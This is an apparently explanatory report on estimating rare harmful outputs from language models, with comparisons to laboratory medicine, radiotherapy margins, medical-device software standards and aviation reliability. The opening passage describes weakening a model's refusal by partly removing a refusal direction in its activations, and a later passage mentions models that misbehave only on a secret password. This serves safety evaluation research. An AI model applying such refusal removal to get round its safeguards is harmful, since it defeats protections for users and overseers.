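To build the altered model, they find the direction in the original model's activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then partly remove it, which makes the model less likely to refuse. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also makes the altered model less like the original, so the importance weights vary more. They therefore try several settings on a tenth of the requests, choose the one that should give the steadiest estimates, and use it for the rest.

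A few large weights can dominate an estimate and make it unsteady. Suppose 100 of 500 answers to a prompt are harmful. If 99 of them have a weight of 1/2,000 and one has a weight of 1/20, the estimate is (99/2,000 + 1/20)/500, or about 2 in 10,000. Without the one heavily weighted answer, it would be about 1 in 10,000.

Judge errors can distort the estimate even more. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer that is equally probable under both models, that answer has a weight of 1 and adds 1/500 to the estimate. If the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, this one error adds 20 times that amount. Because the method needs fewer answers, it would be sensible for a person to check all the flagged ones with large weights.

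The reported saving of 10 to 20 times comes from comparisons with 10,000 ordinary draws per prompt, which are not very precise for rare failures. A prompt that fails 10 times in those draws could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues also left out the prompts that never failed in the ordinary draws. The comparisons therefore support estimates down to about 1 in 10,000, but they can't confirm much smaller ones, such as the paper's estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

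The tests covered only single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering. The formula has a version for reasoning models, but long answers could make the weights very unstable. If the original model's probability for each token were 1% higher than the altered model's, the weight of a 1,000-token answer would be about 21,000.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Even with good estimates for every test prompt, real use will include prompts far riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the worst of them will be. They give each test prompt the score

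$$\psi=-\log(-\log p(x))$$

which rises with p(x) and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then look at how quickly prompts become rarer as the score rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

with constants *a* and *b*. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one prompt in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use.

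Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4 as the prompts became ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, as the line implies, one prompt in 10,000 will fail at least 1% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 10%. An evaluator who tested 1,000 prompts with 20 answers each would probably have seen no failures.

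The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of S(ψ) becomes nearly linear at high values. Jones and colleagues argue only informally that failure scores should follow this family, so the main evidence for the method is how well it works.

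The main experiment used up to 100,000 machine-written prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. To save computation, they usually measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

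The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when using 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

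They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* prompts gets a single answer, which they call the aggregate risk:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p(x_i))$$

The chance of a rare sampled failure occurring in use can be high even if no single prompt fails often. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

In a smaller test closer to real use, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key word from the harmful instructions. Forecasts of the worst prompt's failure rate were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. However, the largest deployment had 10,000 prompts, and the worst of them often failed far more than 1% of the time, so the forecasts had less room to be wrong.

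Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates in place of the fixed sentence. They show that estimates from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings predict the worst failure probabilities among the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. This makes the prediction easier, and it doesn't test how well the forecast works for requests on new topics.

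### When the forecast is too low

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the Jones forecast can fail even when the first assumption holds. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million random prompts would have a 99% chance of including no such prompt, and the line fitted to its results would then describe only the other prompts. Ten billion real queries would include about 100 such prompts.

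They tested the forecast on real WildChat messages marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, they used a sample of 250 prompts to forecast the highest probabilities among 2,050 prompts, and the result was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low on their measure. They were extrapolating by a factor of only about eight, compared with up to 900 in the main experiment by Jones and colleagues.

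The forecast is also biased in the opposite direction. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of plotting the ten highest scores tends to make the line too steep, which pushes forecasts up. This may be why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were underestimates. The upward bias is a poor safeguard against missing a whole kind of prompt, because it depends on random variation in the test and not on what the test left out.

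One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings (a game with a secret password and a maze with rare traps), this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also made the worst failures less likely.

### Rare prompts under greedy decoding

The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated the chance that a random input makes a model produce one particular token under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so every p(x) is 0 or 1, and the incident formula reduces to the share of queries that trigger the output. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and measure how likely a sampled answer is to be a failure. A full forecast for a service that samples its answers needs both the frequency of risky prompts and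 the chance of failure on each one.

Wu and Hilton used very small models, with one to four layers, and artificial inputs such as random strings of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to find tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities using only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once.

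The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected for how rare those inputs were. A competing method split each recorded activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many of these would produce the token, without searching for an input that triggered it.

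The second approach was less accurate, but Wu and Hilton argue that it could work where a search is hopeless. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen result from a good cryptographic hash function (a program that scrambles its input into a fixed-length code), but it is easy to estimate the chance that a random input gives that result. If a model misbehaved only when given a secret password, finding the password would be similarly hard. Neither approach is ready for ordinary safety tests, because harmful answers are much longer than one token and real prompts are not strings of independently chosen tokens.

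Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search methods often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because the two parts of an activation are not really independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves towards the rare output through a series of easier steps, was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could score better. An estimate of zero is the worst of these errors for an evaluator forecasting incidents, because the forecast is then zero for any number of queries.

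## How does medicine separate repeatable from variable errors?

A forecast of incidents does not distinguish repeatable failures from occasional ones, because it includes only the number of harmful answers each will produce. Medicine often does distinguish them. A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, while a *random error* varies between repetitions under those conditions. Medical laboratories measure both errors, radiotherapy clinics give them different weights, and makers of device software follow rules that sometimes apply regardless of how often a failure happens.

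### Bias and imprecision in laboratory tests

When a laboratory measures one blood sample many times, *bias* is the difference between the average result and the reference value, and *imprecision* is the scatter of the results around their average. *Impact of six sigma estimated using the Schmidt-Launsbyn vs. the Westgard equation*, which compares quality scores in a Spanish laboratory programme, uses these definitions. Laboratories usually state imprecision as the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation (SD) as a percentage of the average.

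The amount of scatter depends on what stays the same between measurements. *Repeatability* is the agreement between results when the same staff measure the same sample on the same equipment within a short time. *Reproducibility* is the agreement when the laboratory, staff or equipment differ. An intermediate case is when a single laboratory repeats a measurement over several months.

The same error can count as systematic over a day and random over a year. If a laboratory recalibrates its analyser every morning, each calibration may be off by a slightly different amount. This shifts all of that day's results in the same direction, which looks like bias, but the shift varies from day to day, so over a year it looks like imprecision. Vandra (2026), in *Author's Response to Peer Review Reports*, defends a paper arguing that laboratories have neglected this variable part of systematic error.

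### Adding bias and imprecision together

A doctor usually sees one result, which contains both errors. The *total error* model combines them into one figure:

$$\text{total error} = |\text{bias}| + 1.65 \times \text{CV}$$

If results follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie below the average plus 1.65 standard deviations. A method that reads 2% too high on average, with a coefficient of variation of 3%, has a total error of 2 + (1.65 × 3) = 6.95%, and about 95% of its results will be less than 6.95% too high. The factor of 1.65 accounts only for errors in the direction of the bias. Without bias, the total error would be 4.95%, and about 10% of results would miss by more than that, half of them too high and half too low.

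Here are two imaginary methods with the same total error:

| | Noisy method | Biased method |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2% | 5.3% |
| CV | 3% | 1% |
| Total error | 6.95% | 6.95% |
| Total error after averaging four measurements | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Bias and CV combined by root sum of squares | 3.6% | 5.4% |

Averaging four measurements halves the CV but leaves the bias unchanged, so it helps the noisy method much more. Retesting also helps the noisy method more. Doctors commonly diagnose diabetes if fasting blood glucose is at least 126 mg/dL, and they usually confirm the result with a second test. Suppose a patient's true level is 122 mg/dL on both days. The noisy method would read 126 or higher about 34% of the time, but would do so twice in a row only about 11% of the time. The biased method would do so twice about 95% of the time, so the second test would usually confirm the wrong diagnosis.

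But noise is sometimes a worse problem than bias. Laboratories also calculate a *sigma value*, which is the allowable error minus the bias, divided by the CV. With an allowable error of 10%, the noisy method scores 2.7 and the biased method 4.7. The noisy method's error would exceed 10% in about 4 of every 1,000 results, and the biased method's in about one in a million. For a patient far from any diagnostic limit, the biased method is less likely to give a badly wrong number.

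Laboratory scientists disagree about whether to add bias and imprecision. In the main alternative, *measurement uncertainty*, a laboratory corrects any bias it knows about, then combines the uncertainty of the correction with the imprecision by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This makes sense if the remaining errors are independent and can partly cancel. Supporters of total error reply that laboratories often leave some bias uncorrected, and that this bias shifts every result in the same direction.

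*Analytical Sigma metrics* describes a sometimes heated debate that followed a 2014 conference in Milan, which considered whether to keep the concept of total error. In 2017 a task group published a compromise that acknowledged weaknesses in the total error approach and suggested that measurement uncertainty would eventually dominate. Total error is still in use. *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance*, a review of a long-running study of cholesterol and glucose in Tehran, gives two formulas for total analytical error, the sum and the root sum of squares, which produce different numbers.

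Both approaches need an estimate of the bias, and that estimate depends on the reference a laboratory chooses. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, *The top-down approach to measurement uncertainty* reports a bias of 5.2% in proficiency tests, 3.6% against a certified reference and 2.8% in a scheme that compares laboratories' routine controls. With the reported CV of 2.0%, the total error would be 8.5%, 6.9% or 6.1%.

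Limits on acceptable error also vary. *A practical approach example to measurement uncertainty* lists five limits for testosterone, ranging from 13.6% to 35%. *The top-down approach* reports a testosterone CV of 6.3% and a bias of 6.2% from proficiency tests, which give a total error of 16.6% and meet two of the five limits. With the bias of 5.5% against a certified reference, the total error is 15.9% and meets three.

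### How control rules detect each error

To find out whether a method has changed, laboratories regularly measure *control samples*, whose usual average and standard deviation they already know. They use the Westgard rules to check the results for unusual patterns. Several results in a row on the same side of the average suggest a systematic error, while results far apart on opposite sides suggest that random error has increased.

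A simple calculation shows how well the patterns separate the two errors. It assumes that control results are independent and follow a bell curve. Each figure is the chance that one set of results of the required size breaks the rule:

| Pattern that breaks the rule | Nothing wrong | Average shifts by 2 SDs | SD doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result more than 3 SDs from the average | 0.3% | 16% | 13% |
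| Two in a row more than 2 SDs away on the same side | 0.1% | 25% | 5% |
| Two results more than 2 SDs away on opposite sides | 0.1% | practically 0 | 5% |
| Four in a row more than 1 SD away on the same side | 0.1% | 50% | 2% |
| Ten in a row on the same side of the average | 0.2% | 79% | 0.2% |

All five patterns are rare when nothing is wrong. Ten results on the same side of the mean are strong evidence of a shift, because a larger SD doesn't make this pattern more likely. Two results far apart on opposite sides are strong evidence of more scatter. By this calculation, a shift produces a single result beyond 3 SDs slightly more often than a doubled SD does, although guides usually associate such a result with random error.

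The more specific rules can take longer to detect an error. A laboratory that measures two controls a day needs five days to collect ten results, and may report many biased patient results in the meantime. A single result more than 2 SDs from the mean gives a faster warning, but this occurs 4.6% of the time when nothing is wrong. In the original scheme, such a result prompts staff to check the other rules, but does not by itself stop the laboratory from reporting results.

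The distinction also helps staff find the cause. If results have shifted in one direction, they might check the calibration or a new batch of chemicals. If results have become more scattered, they might look for air bubbles or an unreliable pipette.

### The margin around a tumour

Radiotherapy usually delivers its dose in many daily sessions. Staff cannot position the patient identically each time, so they also treat a margin of tissue around the target. Too small a margin may leave part of the target with too little radiation, while too large a margin gives healthy organs more than necessary.

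*Markerless dynamic tumor tracking (MDTT) radiotherapy using diaphragm as a surrogate* describes a systematic error as a mistake in preparing the treatment, such as drawing the target in the wrong place on a scan. This kind of error affects every session equally and shifts the whole dose away from the target. A random error occurs during treatment, varies from session to session, and blurs the dose around the target.

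The physicist Marcel van Herk and his colleagues proposed a formula that many clinics use to set the margin:

$$\text{margin} = 2.5\,\Sigma + 0.7\,\sigma$$

*A study of the dosimetric impact of daily setup variations* explains how to calculate the two inputs. For each patient, a researcher records the positioning error at every session and finds its mean and standard deviation (SD). Σ is the SD of the patients' means, so it measures how much the systematic error differs between patients. σ is the root mean square of the patients' SDs, so it measures the typical day-to-day variation. The resulting margin should give the target at least 95% of the prescribed dose in 90% of patients, though it doesn't account for rotation of the body.

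If Σ and σ are both 3 mm, the margin is 7.5 + 2.1 = 9.6 mm. Halving Σ reduces it to 5.9 mm, while halving σ reduces it only to 8.6 mm. A clinic with these errors would gain far more from better preparation than from steadier daily positioning.

The weight of 2.5 comes from the spread of systematic errors between patients. A patient whose systematic error is 5 mm receives every session 5 mm off target, so the margin has to cover the full 5 mm. If systematic errors follow a bell curve with the same SD (Σ) in all three dimensions, 90% of patients have an error smaller than 2.5Σ.

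Random errors are less harmful because the total dose is a sum over many positions. The edge of the target may lie slightly outside the beam in one session and well inside it in the next, so what matters is the average dose there. *Reducing the margin in prostate radiotherapy* gives the fuller formula from which 0.7σ is an approximation:

$$\text{margin} = 2.5\,\Sigma + 1.64\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_p^2}-\sigma_p\right)$$

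Here σ<sub>p</sub>, set at 3.2 mm, describes how gradually the dose falls at the edge of the beam. Random errors make the fall more gradual, widening it from σ<sub>p</sub> to √(σ² + σ<sub>p</sub>²). In a bell-curve model of the edge, the dose reaches 95% of its full value 1.64 widths inside the halfway point. Random errors therefore move the 95% point further inside by 1.64 times the part of the formula in brackets.

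| Random error σ | Extra margin, fuller formula | Extra margin, 0.7σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 3 mm | 1.9 mm | 2.1 mm |
| 5 mm | 4.5 mm | 3.5 mm |

The weight of random errors in the margin therefore depends on their size. Small ones add almost no margin because the edge of the beam is already blurred, while larger ones add nearly a millimetre of margin per millimetre of error. The low weight also depends on having many sessions. In a single-session treatment, a random error shifts the entire dose, just as a systematic error does. If Σ and σ were both 3 mm, their combined SD would be 4.2 mm, and covering 90% of patients by the same reasoning would require a margin of about 10.6 mm.

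Other margin formulas weight the two errors differently. *Assessment of three-dimensional set-up errors in conventional head and neck radiotherapy* measured a systematic error (Σ) of 0.96 mm and a random error (σ) of 1.94 mm in the front-to-back direction. The random error was about twice as large, but the systematic error accounts for 2.4 mm of van Herk's 3.76 mm margin. Stroom's formula, 2Σ + 0.7σ, gives 3.28 mm. A third formula, based on a report by the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements, weights the two equally by taking √(Σ² + σ²), the same root sum of squares used in laboratory testing, and gives 2.16 mm.

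Some of these differences reflect different goals. According to *Analysis of the Setup Uncertainty and Margin of the Daily ExacTrac 6D*, Stroom's formula is meant to give 95% of the dose to 99% of the target on average. The same paper uses a version of van Herk's formula that subtracts 3 mm and allows a 1% loss in the chance of controlling a prostate tumour. With both errors at 3 mm, the subtraction reduces the margin from 9.6 mm to 6.6 mm.

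For healthy organs near the target, *Analysis of setup error based on CTVision for nasopharyngeal carcinoma during IGRT* uses 1.3Σ + 0.5σ, which gives the systematic error (Σ) 2.6 times the weight of the random error (σ). In van Herk's formula, the ratio is about 3.6.

### Software failures with an assumed probability of 1

Manufacturers can estimate how often a physical part fails by testing many copies until they wear out. This doesn't work for an ordinary software fault, because every copy of the program contains the same fault. The program fails only when it runs the faulty code under conditions that trigger the fault, so the failure rate depends on how people use the device.

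The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, in May 2006 (IEC, 2006). According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, the standard required manufacturers to assume a probability of 100% for any software malfunction that could lead to a hazard, instead of estimating the failure rate, because experts did not agree on how to calculate the probability of software failure by traditional statistical methods.

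Assuming that software always fails can greatly increase its calculated risk. For example, a program might sometimes display the wrong dose of a medicine. Suppose staff overlook the mistake one time in 20, and the wrong dose then seriously harms one patient in ten. If the program always failed, it would seriously harm one patient in every 200 uses. If it failed once in 10,000 uses, it would seriously harm one in every 2 million. The Johner Institute objects that the 100% assumption would make the calculated risk of most stand-alone software unacceptable, and that a single test with the correct output disproves it.

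Georg Heidenreich, a member of the German standards committee for medicine who followed the drafting discussions, replies that the assumption was only for choosing a safety class. It was meant to stop manufacturers from avoiding strict development rules by claiming their software would rarely fail. This defence is reasonable, because a developer's confidence in untested software is poor evidence that it needs less testing.

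In 2015 an amendment replaced the clause that contained the 100% rule. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) now bases the class on the worst harm that could follow, after taking into account safeguards outside the software:

| Class | Worst case after outside safeguards |
|---|---|
| A | The software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the remaining risk is acceptable |
| B | The remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is a non-serious injury |
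| C | The remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury |

Manufacturers must assume a failure probability of 1 when they choose the class of a pump's software, as the Johner Institute points out. They therefore can't lower the class by claiming that the software rarely fails, though a separate hardware limit on the dose could lower it from C to A. The institute concludes that manufacturers may use more realistic probabilities elsewhere in their risk analysis. It suggests at most 1 in 100 per use for new software that is well built and thoroughly tested, and at most a tenth of that for proven software, but it doesn't derive either figure.

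Annex B of the standard makes this conclusion less certain. It contains only guidance, but practitioners commonly cite it as recommending a probability of 1 for the software failure in risk estimates too, with realistic probabilities for the other events in the chain. In the dosing example, multiplying the one-in-20 and one-in-ten figures would then give a risk of one in 200. The amendment evidently didn't settle the question for everyone, since Manchikanti, in *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304*, asks on a forum for quality professionals whether the value of 1 applies to the whole risk analysis or only to the safety class.

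Probabilities matter in the wider analysis because IEC 62304 relies on ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under ISO 14971, risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Its guidance splits the probability into P1, the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the chance that this situation then causes harm. If a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, the standard requires it to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk, which in practice means judging the risk mainly by severity.

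The second edition of IEC 62304 may replace classes A, B and C with two levels. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft in which one level is roughly equivalent to class A and the other to classes B and C together. The new edition's publication date is uncertain. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee was preparing another committee draft, with a final draft not expected until 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. IEC's own forecast was October 2028. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* dates the start of the final-draft phase to 22 May 2026 and predicts much earlier publication. Johner's account seems more likely because it fits IEC's forecast. The 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment is still the current standard.

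### Reporting a malfunction that happened once

US rules can require a medical device manufacturer to report a malfunction that happened only once and has not hurt anyone. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the manufacturer must report a malfunction in a marketed device if a recurrence, in the same device or a similar one, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The report is due within 30 calendar days after the manufacturer learns of information that reasonably suggests such a malfunction.

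*Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, presumes that any malfunction that has happened once will happen again. This resembles setting the probability of software failure to 1, since the manufacturer doesn't have to estimate whether the malfunction will recur, but still considers how likely it is to cause harm. If a pump once delivered ten times the correct dose, the malfunction is reportable even though the patient escaped injury by luck. A single screen flicker that didn't affect treatment probably isn't reportable.

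FDA also presumes that a malfunction that has already caused or contributed to a death or serious injury is likely to do so again, so the manufacturer must report later cases even if nobody was hurt. This presumption lasts until two years have passed without another death or serious injury, or until the manufacturer has valid data showing that the chance of one is remote. Such data doesn't excuse the manufacturer from reporting the first case.

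Neither the US rule nor FDA's guidance on when to report requires the manufacturer to reproduce a malfunction before reporting it. The manufacturer must investigate each event and evaluate its cause, but it sends a supplemental report if it learns more after the 30-day reporting deadline. Repairing the device during routine service doesn't remove the duty to report.

A manufacturer that fails to reproduce a malfunction may still not have to report it. FDA lists a few exceptions to reporting, such as when the original information was wrong and no event occurred, or when a qualified person such as a doctor or biomedical engineer can reasonably conclude that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause serious harm. Failing to reproduce the malfunction could help show that no event occurred, but it would be weak evidence on its own because an intermittent fault can also disappear in the laboratory.

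## How does aviation separate repeatable from variable errors?

Aircraft manufacturers can usually measure how often a part breaks, but not how often a design mistake will cause trouble. A cracked pipe is a *random hardware failure*, while a wrong formula in the flight software is a *design error*. Aviation rules limit the probability of hardware failures, but deal with design errors mainly by controlling how carefully manufacturers develop and check their systems.

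The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. An error is a mistake by a designer, pilot or mechanic, which may cause a failure but doesn't count as one. Failures include malfunctions as well as loss of function, and *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that malfunctions are often more serious. For example, an altimeter that shows the wrong height is usually more dangerous than one that goes blank.

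### Probability targets for large aircraft

The FAA classifies each *failure condition*, a state of the aircraft that results from one or more failures or errors, by how severe its effects are:

| Class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10<sup>−3</sup> |
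| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10<sup>−9</sup> |

The regulation requires only that catastrophic conditions be "extremely improbable". The figure of 10<sup>−9</sup>, or one in a billion, comes from the guidance, which isn't legally binding. The FAA accepts calculated values up to about three times higher because data on part failures are rarely precise.

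The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to rough assumptions that the British aviation authority made for Concorde in the 1960s. The authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Severe accidents from such faults should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. The authority later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them, so each could occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

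Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. This estimate holds if each aircraft flies about ten hours a day.

A manufacturer can't make a risk look smaller by averaging it over hours when the failure wouldn't matter. If an automatic landing system fails catastrophically once in 100 million landings, averaging the risk over a ten-hour flight would give 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, which meets the target. The FAA instead divides the risk per flight by one hour, which gives 10<sup>−8</sup> and misses the target. Manufacturers should also usually assume a probability of 1 for conditions the aircraft is designed to fly in, such as cloud, though the FAA lists accepted probabilities for some conditions.

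### When one failure would be catastrophic

Designers must assume that any one part can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure the aircraft would survive. A valve that fails once in a trillion hours is therefore unacceptable if its failure alone would bring down the aircraft. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, but manufacturers can't use a probability calculation to claim this exception. Separate rules cover a few special cases, such as bursting engine rotors.

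Aircraft designers usually guard against the failure of a part by installing a second part that can do the same job. If each part fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But this calculation is wrong if a single event can disable both parts, such as a fluid leak, a power loss or bad data from a shared sensor. Failures that share a cause in this way are called *common-cause failures*. The FAA treats any group of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

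### Why copies of the same software fail together

Two computers may have independent hardware failures, but if they run the same program, they share all its design errors. Given the same input and the same internal state, both will compute the same wrong answer. Adding a third computer with the same program and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because all three will agree on the wrong answer.

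Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software failures nevertheless look random in use because the inputs that trigger them arrive at irregular times. The failures of the imaginary model A looked random to its users for the same reason.

A flight control system might receive ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. If one input in a billion triggers a failure, the chance of a failure during the flight is about 0.036%. A program can therefore have a meaningful failure rate even if it is deterministic.

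Manufacturers can try to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write different versions of a program. Butler and Finelli calculate the benefit for three versions that vote once a second, each giving a wrong answer one time in a million. If the versions fail independently, at least two will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the chance of a system failure could be as high as about 1% in a single hour.

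The best-known test of whether versions of a program fail independently is an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of them. Versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent.

Separate teams may make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that their versions can fail together even if they don't, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version gets a random 10% of the hard ones wrong and all the easy ones right. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on one in 10,000. Experiments suggest that using different versions does make a system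 more reliable, though much less than it would if failures were independent.

### Levels of care instead of failure rates

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, is dated 13 December 2011 (FAA, *DO-178B/C Differences Tool*, 2014). It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and test the software (Rapita Systems, *DO-178C Guidance*). The safety classes of IEC 62304, the medical software standard, work in a similar way.

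One requirement for level A is that when a decision in the program depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might sound a warning if the aircraft is low *and* its wheels are up. One test would have both conditions true, and two more would each make a different one false. These three tests would catch a program that ignored the wheels, but they wouldn't reveal that the designer had chosen the wrong height for the warning.

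Rapita's table of the levels also lists failure rates. These are targets for failure conditions of the aircraft, not measured or assumed failure rates for the software, so passing level A doesn't show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

DO-178C doesn't give software a failure rate because there is no agreed way to calculate one for design errors, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* notes. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from how a program was developed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini quote a very similar explanation from the rules in force when they wrote, so this position is decades old.

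The FAA reasons that engineers can test every state of a simple system, but that a complex one has too many states to test. Manufacturers of complex systems therefore use *development assurance*, a planned series of checks that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. Since nobody can measure how likely the remaining errors are to cause a failure, the FAA bases the amount of checking on how much harm a failure could do.

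Littlewood and Strigini consider this insufficient. If a risk analysis says that catastrophic failures must be rarer than one in a billion hours, they argue, the limit should cover design errors too. They also doubt that a good development method can fill the gap. For an evaluator who starts with no other evidence, they calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, the chance that the next project also succeeds is

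$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Ten successes out of ten would therefore leave about an 8% chance that the next program isn't reliable enough. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because a developer can't easily tell whether the first ten programs were.

Development assurance is harder to apply to machine learning. A neural network with fixed weights can be as repeatable as ordinary software, so every aircraft that carries it may misread the same runway image in the same way. But engineers train the network on examples instead of writing a rule for each case, and therefore lack a complete set of detailed requirements to check it against.

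### How long a reliability test would take

Both 1993 papers conclude that ordinary testing can't show that software meets the targets for the most dangerous failures. Butler and Finelli consider a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Running more copies at once shortens the test:

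| Copies under test | Hours until the first expected failure | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 1.14 million |
| 10 | 1 billion | 114,000 |
| 100 | 100 million | 11,400 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 114 |

Even these times are too short for a reliable estimate, because a single failure provides little information about the true rate. Butler and Finelli add that these systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

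Littlewood and Strigini ask instead what an evaluator can conclude if a test runs for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without any failure. For an evaluator with no other evidence, they give the chance of surviving another *t* hours as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next ten hours is about 99%, but the chance of surviving the next million is about 0.1%. The chance of surviving another period as long as the test is always 50%, so an evaluator who wanted even odds of a billion hours without failure would have to test for a billion hours. The 95% upper limit for samples with no failures, used earlier for language models, is stricter. Under that limit, supporting a failure rate of one per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing.

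Prior evidence can shorten the test only if it is very strong. In one of their examples, an evaluator who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they already believed roughly that before the test.

Finding and fixing faults during testing isn't enough either. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing the average time between failures by a factor of 3.7 took nearly 12 times as much total testing. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

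Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which removing bugs reduced a program's failure probability from 98% per input to 0.08%. On that trend, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The exact figure is unreliable because it assumes the trend continues far beyond the data, but the test would be impractical even if the program improved much faster.

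The difficulty is smaller for software that receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 1.3 years if a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Flight control software runs at least ten times a second, so testers can't save time this way.

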